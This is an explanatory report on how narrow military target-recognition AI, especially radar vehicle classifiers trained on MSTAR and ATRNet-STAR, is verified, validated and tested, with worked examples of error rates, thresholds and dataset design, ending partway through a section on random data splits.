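# Testing and Repairing Narrow Target-Recognition AI in Defence

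## What does target-recognition software do, and what do verification and validation mean?

Automatic target recognition software finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns each one to a class. The data may come from an ordinary camera, a thermal camera, a laser scanner or a radar. Militaries want the software to improve intelligence, reduce collateral damage and friendly fire, and let platforms operate with less human control (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, 2020). According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), testing of computer vision began in earnest in the early 1980s. Programmes run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, later supplied shared data and standard measures.

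One of those programmes produced the task that most researchers in the radar branch of the field still use. A model receives a chip, which is a small square cut out around one vehicle in a radar image taken from an aircraft. It must output one of ten names: T-72 or T-62 (tanks), BMP-2 (an infantry fighting vehicle), BTR-60 or BTR-70 (troop carriers), BRDM-2 (a scout car), 2S1 (a howitzer), ZSU-23-4 (an anti-aircraft gun), ZIL-131 (a truck) or D7 (a bulldozer). The chips come from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public dataset from the 1990s.

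A target-recognition model is a narrow system with one stated task, a fixed kind of input and a fixed set of outputs. Many defence organisations start with such systems because they can specify, measure and repair a single task.

The ten-name task leaves out detection, which happens before the chip is cut out. In detection, a person or another program decides that a patch of the image holds something of interest, such as a vehicle, and not a bush or a shed. Classification then puts the object in a category, such as "tank", and identification names the exact type, such as "T-72". Researchers use the last two terms loosely and usually call the ten-name task classification. This does little harm as long as the developers write down the list of permitted answers.

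Software closer to military use can have a longer list of targets. A radar identifier from Sandia, a US national laboratory, runs on the radar's own electronics and covers 34 military ground vehicles. Its developers chose a demonstration set of vehicles so the list could stay unclassified.

### How a model learns the ten names

Nobody writes rules for telling a T-72 from a T-62 in a radar image. Developers use supervised learning instead. They collect chips whose contents they know, attach the correct name to each as a label, and let an algorithm fit a model to the examples. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, puts the size of computer-vision models at up to hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. (The department has also styled itself the Department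 of War since September 2025.)

The model takes in a chip as a grid of brightness values and outputs ten scores, which a standard formula turns into probabilities that add up to one. The training program then computes a penalty called the loss, commonly −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct name. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, moves on to the next batch of chips, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

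The loss formula contains no reference to the vehicle itself, so any pattern in the chip that goes with the right label will lower the loss. The ten probabilities must add up to one, so a chip showing an eleventh vehicle or bare ground still gets one of the ten names unless the designers add a way to reject it.

Labelled examples can be simulated. Sandia's developers trained their identifier entirely on radar images that they computed from CAD models of the vehicles.

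### What the radar image shows

A synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft and records the echoes. A processor combines the echoes from many points along the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them, because a longer antenna resolves finer detail. In MSTAR the resolution is about 0.3 metres, so a tank seven metres long spans about two dozen resolution cells. Radar works at night, in nearly all weather and over long distances. However, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that an active sensor gives away its own position.

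In the radar image, the target appears as a cluster of bright points, because corners and flat plates on a vehicle reflect energy straight back to the radar. The vehicle also blocks the beam, which leaves a dark shadow on its far side. Everything else is clutter, which in MSTAR is mostly the grainy return from grass.

The radar image also changes with the viewing angle. When the vehicle turns, different plates and corners face the radar, so bright points appear, vanish and move. The image also depends on the depression angle, δ, which is the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor looks down at the target. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a shadow of length h/tan(δ), so a vehicle 2.5 metres high has a shadow of 9.3 metres at 15° and 1.4 metres at 60°. The top of the vehicle also shifts towards the radar in the image, because it is nearer to the antenna than the base. This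 shift, called layover, is roughly h·tan(δ), or 0.7 metres at 15° and 4.3 metres at 60° for the same vehicle. A model that works on pixels can therefore receive rather different inputs for the same truck at two depression angles.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 chips, of which 100 show a tank, 100 show a truck and 800 show only ground. They tally the model's answers in a confusion matrix, with the true class in the rows and the model's answer in the columns. The counts below are invented.

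| Truth | Output: tank | Output: truck | Output: no vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 80 | 12 | 8 | 100 |
| Truck | 10 | 85 | 5 | 100 |
| No vehicle | 16 | 24 | 760 | 800 |

Detection probability is the share of real targets that the model reports. The model reported 187 of the 200 vehicles as a vehicle of some kind, so its detection probability is 93.5%. If detection means reporting a tank as a tank, the figure is 80%, so anyone who quotes a detection probability has to say what counts as a detection. The false alarm rate is the share of empty chips that the model reports as vehicles. It did this for 40 of the 800 empty chips, or 5%. Precision is the share of positive reports that are true. The model reported "tank" 106 times and was right 80 times, so its precision for tanks is 75%.

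Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 92.5%. Research papers quote this figure most, and it is the easiest to misread. A model that output "no vehicle" for every chip would score 80% here without detecting any vehicles.

The false alarm rate needs the same care, because most of the ground in real surveillance is empty. If 100,000 chips included only 100 vehicles, then at the rates above the model would find about 94 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms, more than fifty for every vehicle it found. The standard MSTAR task doesn't measure false alarms on empty ground, since every chip in it contains a vehicle.

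Developers can usually reduce missed detections by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-attack detector. If the contract pays for a high detection probability, training will put avoiding missed attacks above almost everything else, and false alarms may become so frequent that troops cannot use the device. The right balance depends on what commanders would accept, which developers cannot work out from the data.

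### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a model or dataset meets its specification. Validation means checking that it is adequate for the intended mission, environment and way of use. Machine-learning engineers use the word differently in "validation set", which means the data they use to tune a model during training.

The Department of Defense first verifies and validates the data. Verifying a dataset means confirming that it is fit for training and testing a model: the labels are correct, the format and scaling are consistent, there are enough examples, and nobody has deliberately corrupted them. Validating it means confirming that the examples cover the mission's conditions in realistic proportions, that every category the mission needs has a label, and that any simulated images are equivalent to real ones in operation. Three hundred correctly labelled image chips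 of T-72s on dry grass could pass verification and still be the wrong data for a mission in snowy forest. The National Academies make nearly the same distinction between "sound" data, in which every sample is a legitimate input, and "complete" data, which cover the whole range of inputs, and regard completeness as clearly the harder of the two.

Verification establishes that a model has learned its task, meaning that it performs reasonably well on data that developers kept out of training. Validation establishes that its performance is adequate for the intended environment and for the concept of employment, the military term for how a force plans to use a system. A third step, accreditation, is an authority's official approval for a specific use. As of February 2025, the US military services had published no procedures for taking machine-learning models through these steps, although department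 policy already required them.

A network can pass verification and still fail validation. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to tell 40 civilian vehicle types apart, using radar chips from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It correctly identified 96.8% of held-out chips from those scenes, compared with 2.5% for guessing, which is a convincing verification by the definition above. On chips from a city, a factory site and woodland, its accuracy fell to 22.8%, so it fails validation badly for any mission that includes towns.

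The first figure is a little inflated because Shaya also used the held-out chips to choose when to stop training, but that cannot explain a gap of 74 points. Other networks also did poorly. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the dataset, tested ten networks on the same change of scene, and the best reached 33.6%. Shaya's network might still be adequate for a force that meant to use it only over sand and bare soil. Whether a model is adequate depends on its use, so it has to be assessed again for each new use.

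### Developmental and operational testing

Military test organisations also divide their work by purpose and stage. Engineers use developmental testing during design to learn whether the product meets the contract and its key performance requirements, where it breaks and what to change. The results inform the decision to start low-rate production. Operational testing comes later and has typical military users operate the system under realistic conditions, to find out whether a unit can do its job with it. In the US, officials review those results before approving full-rate production.

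The Department of Defense wants developmental testers to support both verification and validation, rather than leaving validation to operational testing. It also wants them to join a project early enough to point out when a training objective does not match the mission. That seems right for a recognition model, since the mismatch in Shaya's experiment showed up on a computer with recorded chips, long before a flight test would have been needed.

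### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

Much of the published evidence on radar vehicle recognition rests on two collections.

| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, 1990s | National University of Defense Technology, China, 2023–2024 |
| Vehicles | 10 military types | 40 civilian types |
| Scenes | Grass | City, factory, woodland, sandstone, bare soil |
| Depression angles | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
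| Radar bands | X | X and Ku (a higher frequency) |
| Resolution | 0.3 m | 0.12–0.15 m |
| Position in chip | Centred | Random offset |
| Images | 14,557 | 97,375 |

MSTAR is old, but the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) still offers it for download on its *Available Data* page, and Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of the studies in the field rely on it. The collectors imaged each vehicle from all sides, at steps of about one degree. They recorded three individual T-72s and three BMP-2s by serial number, so testers can check whether a model trained on one T-72 recognises another.

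ATRNet-STAR is the larger and more varied set, though its coverage is less even than the table suggests, because only 11 of its 40 types appear in the woodland and bare-soil scenes. Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this total counts every chip twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Collection took eight people six months, and labelling took another fourteen people and two inspectors about four months. The amount of work involved is a large part of why public sets of this kind are so rare.

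Both datasets come with two sorts of test. Under a standard operating condition, the training and test images are taken in similar circumstances. MSTAR's version trains on 3,671 chips taken at 17° and tests on 3,203 taken at 15°, a small change that lengthens the shadow of a 2.5-metre-high vehicle by about a metre. Deep networks now score around 99% on this test. ATRNet-STAR's main standard condition randomly assigns 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing, so near-identical views of one vehicle can appear in both sets.

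Extended operating conditions are deliberate differences between training and test conditions. The idea dates from the MSTAR programme, whose planners meant these conditions to reflect real battlefields. In a paper on the programme, Keydel, Lee and Moore warned that a recogniser that compares targets with measured examples can cope only with the scenarios those examples represent. They hoped to overcome this limit with software that predicted a target's radar signature for each new situation. Today's networks learn from stored image chips, so they face the same limit.

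MSTAR has little data for such tests. The usual change-of-angle test, at 30° and 45°, covers three of the ten vehicles, and researchers simulate noise and obstruction by altering the images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard condition in the literature and more than 33 of the extended ones, so a reader told only "99% on MSTAR" cannot tell which test the model passed. ATRNet-STAR has five official extended conditions, each changing one factor: the scene, the depression angle, the direction the vehicle faces, the radar band or the polarisation (the orientation of the radar wave).

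A score under a standard condition is evidence for verification. A score under an extended condition is evidence for validation only to the extent that the change in condition resembles one expected in the mission. ATRNet-STAR's drones flew in light wind with no rain or snow, so even a perfect score on all five of its extended conditions would not show whether the software works on a winter mission.

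## Why is a narrow recognition task easier to test than a general system?

Shaya's network clearly did badly in towns. Each chip showed a known vehicle and the network output one of 40 names, so a short program could count the matches. A general-purpose assistant is harder to test. It runs on a large language model, which learns from an enormous collection of documents to produce text in reply to text. If a staff officer asks it how a brigade should cross a river, two experienced officers may disagree about whether its plan is good, and they have no correct plan to compare it with.

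Much of the case for starting with narrow systems is that they are easier to test than general ones. The case has several parts, and some are stronger than others.

### The list of outputs and the answer key

The ten-name task has ten possible outputs, so a model can make 90 kinds of mistake (nine wrong names for each of the ten vehicles). A test team can review all 90 in advance and decide how much each one matters. For example, mistaking a D7 bulldozer for a T-72 could get a construction crew killed, but calling a T-72 a T-62 may change nothing, since a commander would treat both as enemy tanks.

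An assistant that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^100 possible answers, or about 10^470. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are far too many to list. The test team can't list in advance every kind of mistake to look for, such as an invented grid reference in an otherwise sound plan. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center, which does research for the Department of Defense, says in slides from 2025 that tests of a language model have to be more varied and are harder to carry out because the model can perform many different functions.

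Testers can also check each of a recognition model's answers because, as the Department of Defense notes, every input in supervised learning has a known correct output. The department contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a sequence of choices by trial and reward, as game-playing programs do. Testers can judge those choices only at the end of the task, by how well the model reached its goal. For a war plan, even the outcome is weak evidence of the plan's quality, because a good plan can fail through bad luck and nobody can fight the battle again with a different one.

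Shared tests for planning are also scarce. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds few proper benchmarking studies. A benchmark is a standard dataset with a standard measure, and the paper's examples of what one could score include answers to military planning questions.

Having checkable answers probably matters more for testing than having few possible outputs. Verbruggen (2020), in *AI & Military Procurement*, argued that AI suits narrow tasks with a clear purpose and little ambiguity about the correct outcome. One of her counterexamples is an American experiment with software that assesses whether candidates would suit Marine Corps special operations. Such a program could have only two outputs, "suitable" and "unsuitable", and still be very hard to test. Nobody can observe suitability directly, and rejected candidates never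 do the job, so there is no way to check whether rejecting them was a mistake.

### The operating envelope

The developers of a vehicle recogniser can specify its operating envelope in a few lines: X-band radar, 0.3-metre resolution, depression angles from 15° to 17°, dry grass, ten named vehicles, no camouflage. Users can then check whether a planned mission falls within that envelope.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" work on the most advanced general models looks for dangers that don't depend on any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. A commander may well want both kinds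 of evidence, but upstream results won't show whether an AI assistant can plan a river crossing.

With a general assistant, the user sets the task while typing. The Department of Defense observes that people often use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other media) for purposes quite different from those it was trained for, and that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. A test team may therefore have to find out both how well the model does the stated task and which other tasks it can do reliably, and the list of other tasks has no natural end. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, describe the same difficulty for safety engineers, whose established methods assume a bounded context that a general-purpose system can exceed.

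One remedy is to limit how a general system is used. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) sets out an "operational design domain" for AI as part of a framework for assessing risk. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a vehicle may operate. For a general assistant, this would mean choosing a few uses and testing those. That is sensible, but it protects a force only if its users keep to those uses.

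Free-form input can also be hard to interpret. In a Finnish experiment reported in *Defining Autonomous Functionalities of Narrow Artificial Intelligences* (Andersson, Laine and Okkonen, 2025), 458 people, mostly conscripts, fought battles in a simulator. A platoon with 16 robotic ground vehicles defended against a mechanised infantry company. In alternate scenarios, officers hidden from the platoon played an AI that controlled the vehicles, and the platoon could reach them only through a message screen. The soldiers' orders were often so ambiguous or incoherent that even these human operators misunderstood them.

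Andersson and colleagues recommend a fixed format for orders, like an artillery call for fire, with slots for the location, action, target and weapon. They also advise restricting military AI to specific, well-defined tasks. Their evidence comes from reports by five operators and seven observers, and doesn't include a count of how many orders went wrong. Still, the "AI" in the experiment was a person, so the fault lay in the orders, and a better language model would not remove it. A radar recogniser avoids this problem because it takes no orders in words.

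### Counting errors and repairing them

When each output can be scored as right or wrong, testers can use ordinary statistics. In the invented example from the previous section, the model named 80 of 100 tanks correctly. If those 100 chips are a random sample of the tank chips the system will process in use, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on tanks runs from about 71% to 87%. A larger test would narrow the interval, and a programme manager can decide whether the extra precision is worth the cost.

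Testers can also give an assistant 1,000 questions and calculate a confidence interval for its score, but somebody has to grade the answers, and graders differ. The interval applies only to questions like the ones in the test, and nobody can say what a random sample of everything officers might ask would look like. A recogniser's test results also depend on the sample, but its developers can at least describe the population they should be sampling from.

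Repair is easier too. When a recogniser misidentifies a chip, the engineers have the chip, the correct label and, if they built the model, all of its training data. They can look for wrong labels or missing conditions. In Shaya's experiment, for example, the lack of towns in the training chips is an obvious possible cause. The engineers can then add data or change the model, retrain it and repeat the same test.

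The Department of Defense points out that a model's parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation, so engineers can't find the cause of an error by inspecting them. Repair is therefore closer to trial and error, in which engineers change something and see whether the errors go away. Training also involves chance, so the same data can produce different models on different runs, and a modest improvement after a repair may be partly luck.

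For a large language model, each of these steps is harder. The training set is enormous, and a military buyer often has no access to it. The product may combine several models trained by different methods. A change that fixes one bad answer can worsen answers to other kinds of question, and the model's uses are too open-ended for testers to list everything that needs retesting.

### Who has argued for starting narrow

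In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation CNA, Ilachinski (2020) advised the US military that AI was best suited to narrow tasks with ample data, on which it had already outperformed people. His examples include predictive maintenance and wide-area motion imagery (aerial video of a large area). He thought AI would be riskier to apply to messier and more ill-defined problems. Verbruggen worried that militaries would field AI too early, and that soldiers who trusted it would stop paying attention.

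Ilachinski and Verbruggen both mixed two reasons for doubting general systems. The first was that the AI of 2020 did badly at open-ended work and at carrying skills from one problem to another. This reason is weaker now, since general-purpose models do a great deal of work that seemed out of reach then. The second was that nobody could test such systems properly. Ilachinski noted that complex environments have too many possible states to specify in advance or test exhaustively, and Verbruggen pointed to the lack of formal methods for verifying and validating autonomous systems. Greater capability doesn't solve this problem, because there is still no set of correct answers to check a planner's output against, and a better planner's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

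The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends starting with narrow tasks through "task-based certification", which is modelled on how human operators earn qualifications one at a time. Testers break a mission into smaller tasks, set measures such as accuracy and time to completion, and certify the system for limited operations. They add tasks as evidence accumulates and withhold certificates where they lack proof that the system is trustworthy. The department warns that scoring can become subjective when a task requires complex decisions, which may have no single correct answer to test against.

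In April 2020, Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told an online event that government AI projects need very specific goals and capabilities to win funding and approval, but that this specificity usually becomes the main obstacle to more general use later. Route Fifty's *Confidence, scope, scalability challenge military AI*, which reported his remarks, adds that many of the military's AI programs performed better when narrowly scoped and worse when scaled up, though it gives no figures.

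In vehicle recognition, the short list of names, the single radar band and the small range of angles make the test manageable, but a second customer will want to change all of them. A navy that needs to identify ships must collect new images, retrain the model and test it again. Mulchandani's answer was to design products for reuse from the start. A general-purpose model goes further, since many users can share one purchase. But each new use still needs its own validation, and the extra testing offsets some of the work saved in development.

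### What DoD Manual 5000.101 covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines survivability and lethality. The manual covers systems that use machine learning but concentrates on supervised learning because it is the most mature area for such procedures. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these mature.

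That had not happened by July 2026, when the department's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the manual with its original date and no change number.

The exclusion doesn't ban generative AI, and a generative system bought through the department's normal acquisition process still falls under the general policy on operational testing. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the operational test office, states that the parent instruction covers every system acquired this way. However, this manual doesn't provide procedures for testing generative systems.

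The Department of Defense had already been trying to fill the gap. In February, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had given Scale AI a one-year contract to produce a trustworthy way of testing large language models. The work was to include test sets for jobs such as organising the findings of after-action reports, in which units review what they did. The manual nonetheless did not cover generative AI that December, and two months later the department described generative AI testing as a discipline still in its infancy.

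The manual sets its scope by technique, which only roughly matches the arguments for narrow systems. If a generative model has to choose one of the ten MSTAR names for each chip, testers can score it just as they score a conventional classifier, but the manual doesn't apply to it. A supervised model that grades recruits would be the kind of AI the manual concentrates on, although testers would have no reliable answer key for it. Technique is still a reasonable rule of thumb, because people mostly want generative models for their open-ended output.

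### Few outputs, unlimited inputs

The most serious objection to this argument is that a short list of outputs does not limit the inputs. Ten vehicles, 72 headings (one every 5°), four depression angles, five kinds of terrain, four states of weather and three of damage make 172,800 combinations. Even ATRNet-STAR has fewer than 100,000 images. That count also leaves out camouflage nets, open hatches, decoys and any new countermeasures the enemy devises.

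In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, Kroll and Berzins (2022) distinguish closed-world problems from open-world ones. Checking a face against a list of staff who may enter a building is a closed-world problem, while identifying whoever happens to walk past is an open-world one. They argue that even a classifier that can reject objects outside its list still has the open-world problem, because it is hard to bound how well it will reject them. On this view, a recogniser with ten names on its list faces an open-world problem once it flies over a real battlefield, where it can encounter objects that are not on the list.

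They also say that performance in real use is necessarily lower than test estimates. It probably will be, because teams usually collect test images in good weather, from vehicles in good repair, with no enemy trying to fool them. But "necessarily" is too strong, since a test set can be harder than the mission.

The Department of Defense largely agrees with this objection. Its AI guidebook states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because of unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opaque models, very large numbers of parameters and a complicated dependence on the training data. None of these factors depends on how many outputs a model has, and all of them can affect a vehicle classifier.

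The guidebook compares machine-learning models with aircraft. Engineers can describe an aircraft's performance envelope by altitude, speed and weather, and within it the aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly. If the aircraft flies well at 3,000 metres and at 5,000, they can assume that it flies well at 4,000. There are exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound, but engineers can use physics to predict where they will occur. With many machine-learning models, a small change in input can cause a large change in output, and there is usually no theory for predicting where. A recogniser that works at 15° and 30° could fail at 22°. Unacceptable results may occur at scattered points throughout the envelope as well as at its edges.

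This undermines a standard method of test planning, in which testers choose well-spaced conditions and interpolate between them. The department warns that this method tends to overestimate how predictable machine-learning systems are and can miss their worst behaviour. It therefore wants average and worst-case performance measured separately, and measuring the worst case requires testers to search for failures. The confidence interval for the tank example describes only the average over chips like those in the sample. A model could have a true rate of 85% and still fail nearly every time on one combination of heading and terrain.

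### Where the advantage stops

The objection applies at least as strongly to general systems, which face the same unlimited world and take free text as well, so it doesn't reverse the comparison. It does limit the sense in which a recognition task is easier to test. The task is easy to score, so each new condition takes fairly little work to check once the images exist. If a test team has doubts about snow, it can image the ten vehicles in snow and find out the same day how many the model got right. Collecting more images would not show whether a general system's river-crossing plan was good.

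But the team can't learn from a score that snow was the condition to worry about, or how many other bad conditions remain. A narrow task therefore makes verification much easier, but helps less with validation. Testers can show fairly quickly that a recogniser is inadequate for a mission, as Shaya did for towns. To show that it is adequate, they have to judge whether they have tried the conditions that matter, which the enemy partly determines.

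Most of the advantage comes from the task rather than the type of model. A force could give a general-purpose model the same ten names and the same radar chips, forbid any other output, and test it in the same way. The result would be evidence about vehicle recognition under those restrictions, but it would be very little evidence about how the model would respond if an officer asked it for a plan.

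## How is a test of one recognition task designed?

To plan a test of a recogniser, planners turn a commander's need into a numerical target that the model has to reach. They decide where the system must work, what counts as success and which images to use as evidence. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) describe four steps that apply to any military system. Testers identify the tasks, choose measurable outcomes, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test points from which they can infer performance across the conditions. They argue that AI doesn't change these steps but makes some of the standard techniques for carrying them out less effective. For image recognisers, much of the difficulty is in picking test points, because thousands of images can provide very little independent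 evidence.

### From the mission to the operating envelope

In an invented example, a brigade holds a line across dry grassland and wants to use a drone and the ten-vehicle recogniser to search the ground in front of it. A detection program cuts out chips, the recogniser examines each one, and an analyst looks at every vehicle it reports before anyone acts. For this job, the recogniser needs an eleventh output, "none of these", for chips that show bare ground or some other vehicle.

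The envelope sketched earlier, for dry grass and a narrow range of depression angles, suits this job but omits the vehicle's heading, the radar's polarisation, and whether vehicles may stand close together or partly behind something.

The data can have gaps like these too. For ATRNet-STAR, Liu and colleagues imaged vehicles at headings 5° apart in the city but 30° apart in the other scenes. They kept the vehicles a set distance from one another, so tests on this dataset can't support a claim about vehicles parked side by side. They also could not label some heavily hidden vehicles. The tests probably overstate a model's performance on hidden vehicles because some of the hardest cases are missing from the dataset.

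### A requirement that testers can measure

"Identify enemy armour reliably" describes the need fairly but can't be tested as written. A measurable version might require that, within the envelope, the system miss fewer than 1% of the vehicles of each type and report a vehicle on no more than 2% of empty chips. A miss means answering "none of these" to a chip that shows one of the ten vehicles. The brigade would want separate limits on naming the wrong vehicle, with a strict one for calling a bulldozer a tank.

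The words "of each type" matter because a high overall score can hide failures on one type. If the ten types are equally common, a recogniser that is perfect on nine of them and wrong on half the bulldozers still scores 95% overall. Testers can average over types, which gives each type equal weight, or over chips, which gives more weight to types with more chips. Both averages are 95% in this example, so the requirement needs a minimum for every type.

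The Department of Defense's chemical-attack detector shows how a metric can look sensible but be wrong for the mission. Suppose the device samples the air once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. Even a 1% false alarm rate would make the unit rush to put on masks about 14 times a day. If the contract rewarded only the detection of attacks, the contractor would still have met the specification.

Even when a metric includes false alarms, somebody still has to decide how much each kind of error counts. A popular compromise is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (also called detection probability). A model with 95% precision and 70% recall has the same F1 score, about 0.81, as one with 70% precision and 95% recall. An analyst with time to spare might prefer the second model because it finds more vehicles, while an overworked analyst might prefer the first because it wastes less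 time on false alarms. The department wants testers to know both what the developers are optimising and what the contract rewards.

### Choosing the threshold

The recogniser outputs ten probabilities. If the highest reaches a threshold, the software reports the corresponding vehicle; otherwise, it answers "none of these". Lowering the threshold detects more vehicles but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection probability against false alarm rate for every threshold.

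The figures below are invented. They assume that an hour's search yields 20 chips with vehicles and 2,000 without.

| Threshold | Vehicles detected | False alarm rate | Reports per hour | Vehicles missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70% | 0.5% | 24 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 85% | 2% | 57 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 93% | 6% | 139 | 1.4 |
| 0.60 | 97% | 15% | 319 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | 99% | 40% | 820 | 0.2 |

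The curve bends most sharply near 0.80, where the gap between the detection and false alarm rates is widest. Engineers call this bend the knee and often treat it as the best compromise. But if the brigade's analyst can check only 60 reports an hour, a setting of 0.80 would produce more than twice that many. The brigade would have to use 0.90 and accept three missed vehicles an hour.

A convoy commander might use the same model to check a short stretch of road that yields 100 empty chips. At a threshold of 0.60, the model would raise about 15 false alarms, which is tolerable when a missed tank could destroy the convoy. The department also warns that the knee may be the wrong choice for a mission. It suggests that developers train several trial models with different penalties for each kind of error, to see what is achievable before anyone fixes the specification.

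No threshold in the table satisfies both limits in the brigade's requirement, so either the model or the requirement has to change. Finding this out from a curve is much cheaper than finding it out from a field trial. Once the developers have an adequate model, they should choose its threshold using the validation set. If they pick the threshold that scores best on the test chips, the score will overstate how well the model will do on new chips.

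### Four datasets and who may see them

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024) divides a project's data into four sets.

| Dataset | What it is for | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model; it cannot serve as evidence of operational performance | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Checking progress and tuning settings such as the number of layers; same population as the training set | Developers, with access for testers |
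| Test | Finding the finished model's capabilities and limits; may come from the same population | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance; shares no item with the other three | Testers only |

Developers may not see the independent test set, but testers may see everything, including the training data, which they need to tell whether their own chips are new to the model. Testers don't always get that data. Porter and colleagues report that contractors' proprietary claims had already made several systems black boxes to their testers. The manual therefore makes the programme manager responsible for access. It also requires a "trusted agent", who helps the test organisations build the test data and withhold it from developers.

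If the training, validation and test sets all come from one week's flying over one field, a model could score 99% on each and still fail on wet grass. The independent test set therefore has to include out-of-distribution data as well as familiar examples. For the brigade, the out-of-distribution data might include wet grass, a T-72 carrying fuel drums, an eleventh vehicle or a chip spoiled by a sensor fault. Some of these conditions fall within the operating envelope even though the training data lack them. For those outside it, the right answer may be "none of these".

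Testers should score the familiar and unfamiliar chips separately. If four-fifths of the chips are familiar and the model gets 99% of those right but only 40% of the rest, the combined score is 87%, which looks respectable. The separate scores show that the new conditions are the problem.

The department also wants the independent test set to grow, with the requirements and test plans defining how. A first collection will never cover the whole envelope, and the enemy will field new equipment. Developers also learn a little about a hidden set each time they hear a score on it and retrain. The manual suggests judging whether the set is good enough by measuring how much it differs from the training set and whether combinations of conditions that occur in the field also occur in the data. For example, a dataset might have plenty of tanks and woodland but no tanks in woodland.

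However, the department may hold sensitive mission data that would help to train a model but that it can't share with the company building it (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*). Test data are also scarce early in development. A programme with only 400 real images of a new enemy vehicle has to decide how many to use for training and how many for testing. Keeping all of them for the test would give a trustworthy measurement, but the model would be worse because it hadn't trained on any of them.

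### Verifying and validating the data

The Department of Defense's guidebook gives test teams a list of questions about a dataset. The right-hand column below applies each one to the brigade's recogniser.

| Question | A check for the ten-vehicle recogniser |
|---|---|
| **Verification** | |
| Are the data and labels correct? | Compare a sample of chips with the log of which vehicle stood where |
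| Is the format right? | Confirm that every chip has the same size and records its angles |
| Is the scaling consistent? | Compare brightness between flights |
| Are the data relevant? | Confirm the radar band and resolution |
| Are there enough, with enough variety? | Count the chips for each type at each heading |
| Are they free from poisoning (deliberate corruption)? | Look for a mark that appears with only one label |
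| Are they free from unwanted bias? | Look for a type that appears at only one site or on only one day |
| **Validation** | |
| Do they cover the whole mission? | Compare the chips with the envelope, condition by condition |
| Are the proportions realistic? | Compare the mix of vehicles and empty ground with past surveillance |
| Do all features that matter to the mission have labels? | Check that other vehicles have a label of their own |
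| Are simulated data equivalent to real data? | Compare the model's errors on simulated and real chips |
| Have the owners dealt with secrecy, privacy and property rights? | Confirm that testers may hold and use the chips |

SAMPLE is a public dataset that pairs real radar images with simulated ones. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), its vehicles face only between 10° and 80°. It has no views from directly in front, behind or the side, which may be the hardest to recognise. Even if every label were right, the dataset would still fail the first validation question for any mission in which vehicles can face any direction.

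Poor proportions in a training set can also cause errors. The guidebook uses the word "giraffing" for when a model reports giraffes in pictures without any because its training set had too many. To check simulated data, the guidebook suggests principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. If simulated chips vary in very different directions from real ones, the simulation is probably flawed. A match is weaker evidence that the simulation is sound, because the model may rely on some detail that the comparison missed.

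### Why random splits inflate scores

The easiest way to make a test set is to shuffle all the chips and put some aside, but with radar chips this can ruin the test. The guidebook gives 10% to 30% as the typical share to put aside. It also recommends that the sets be statistically similar, which shuffling achieves.

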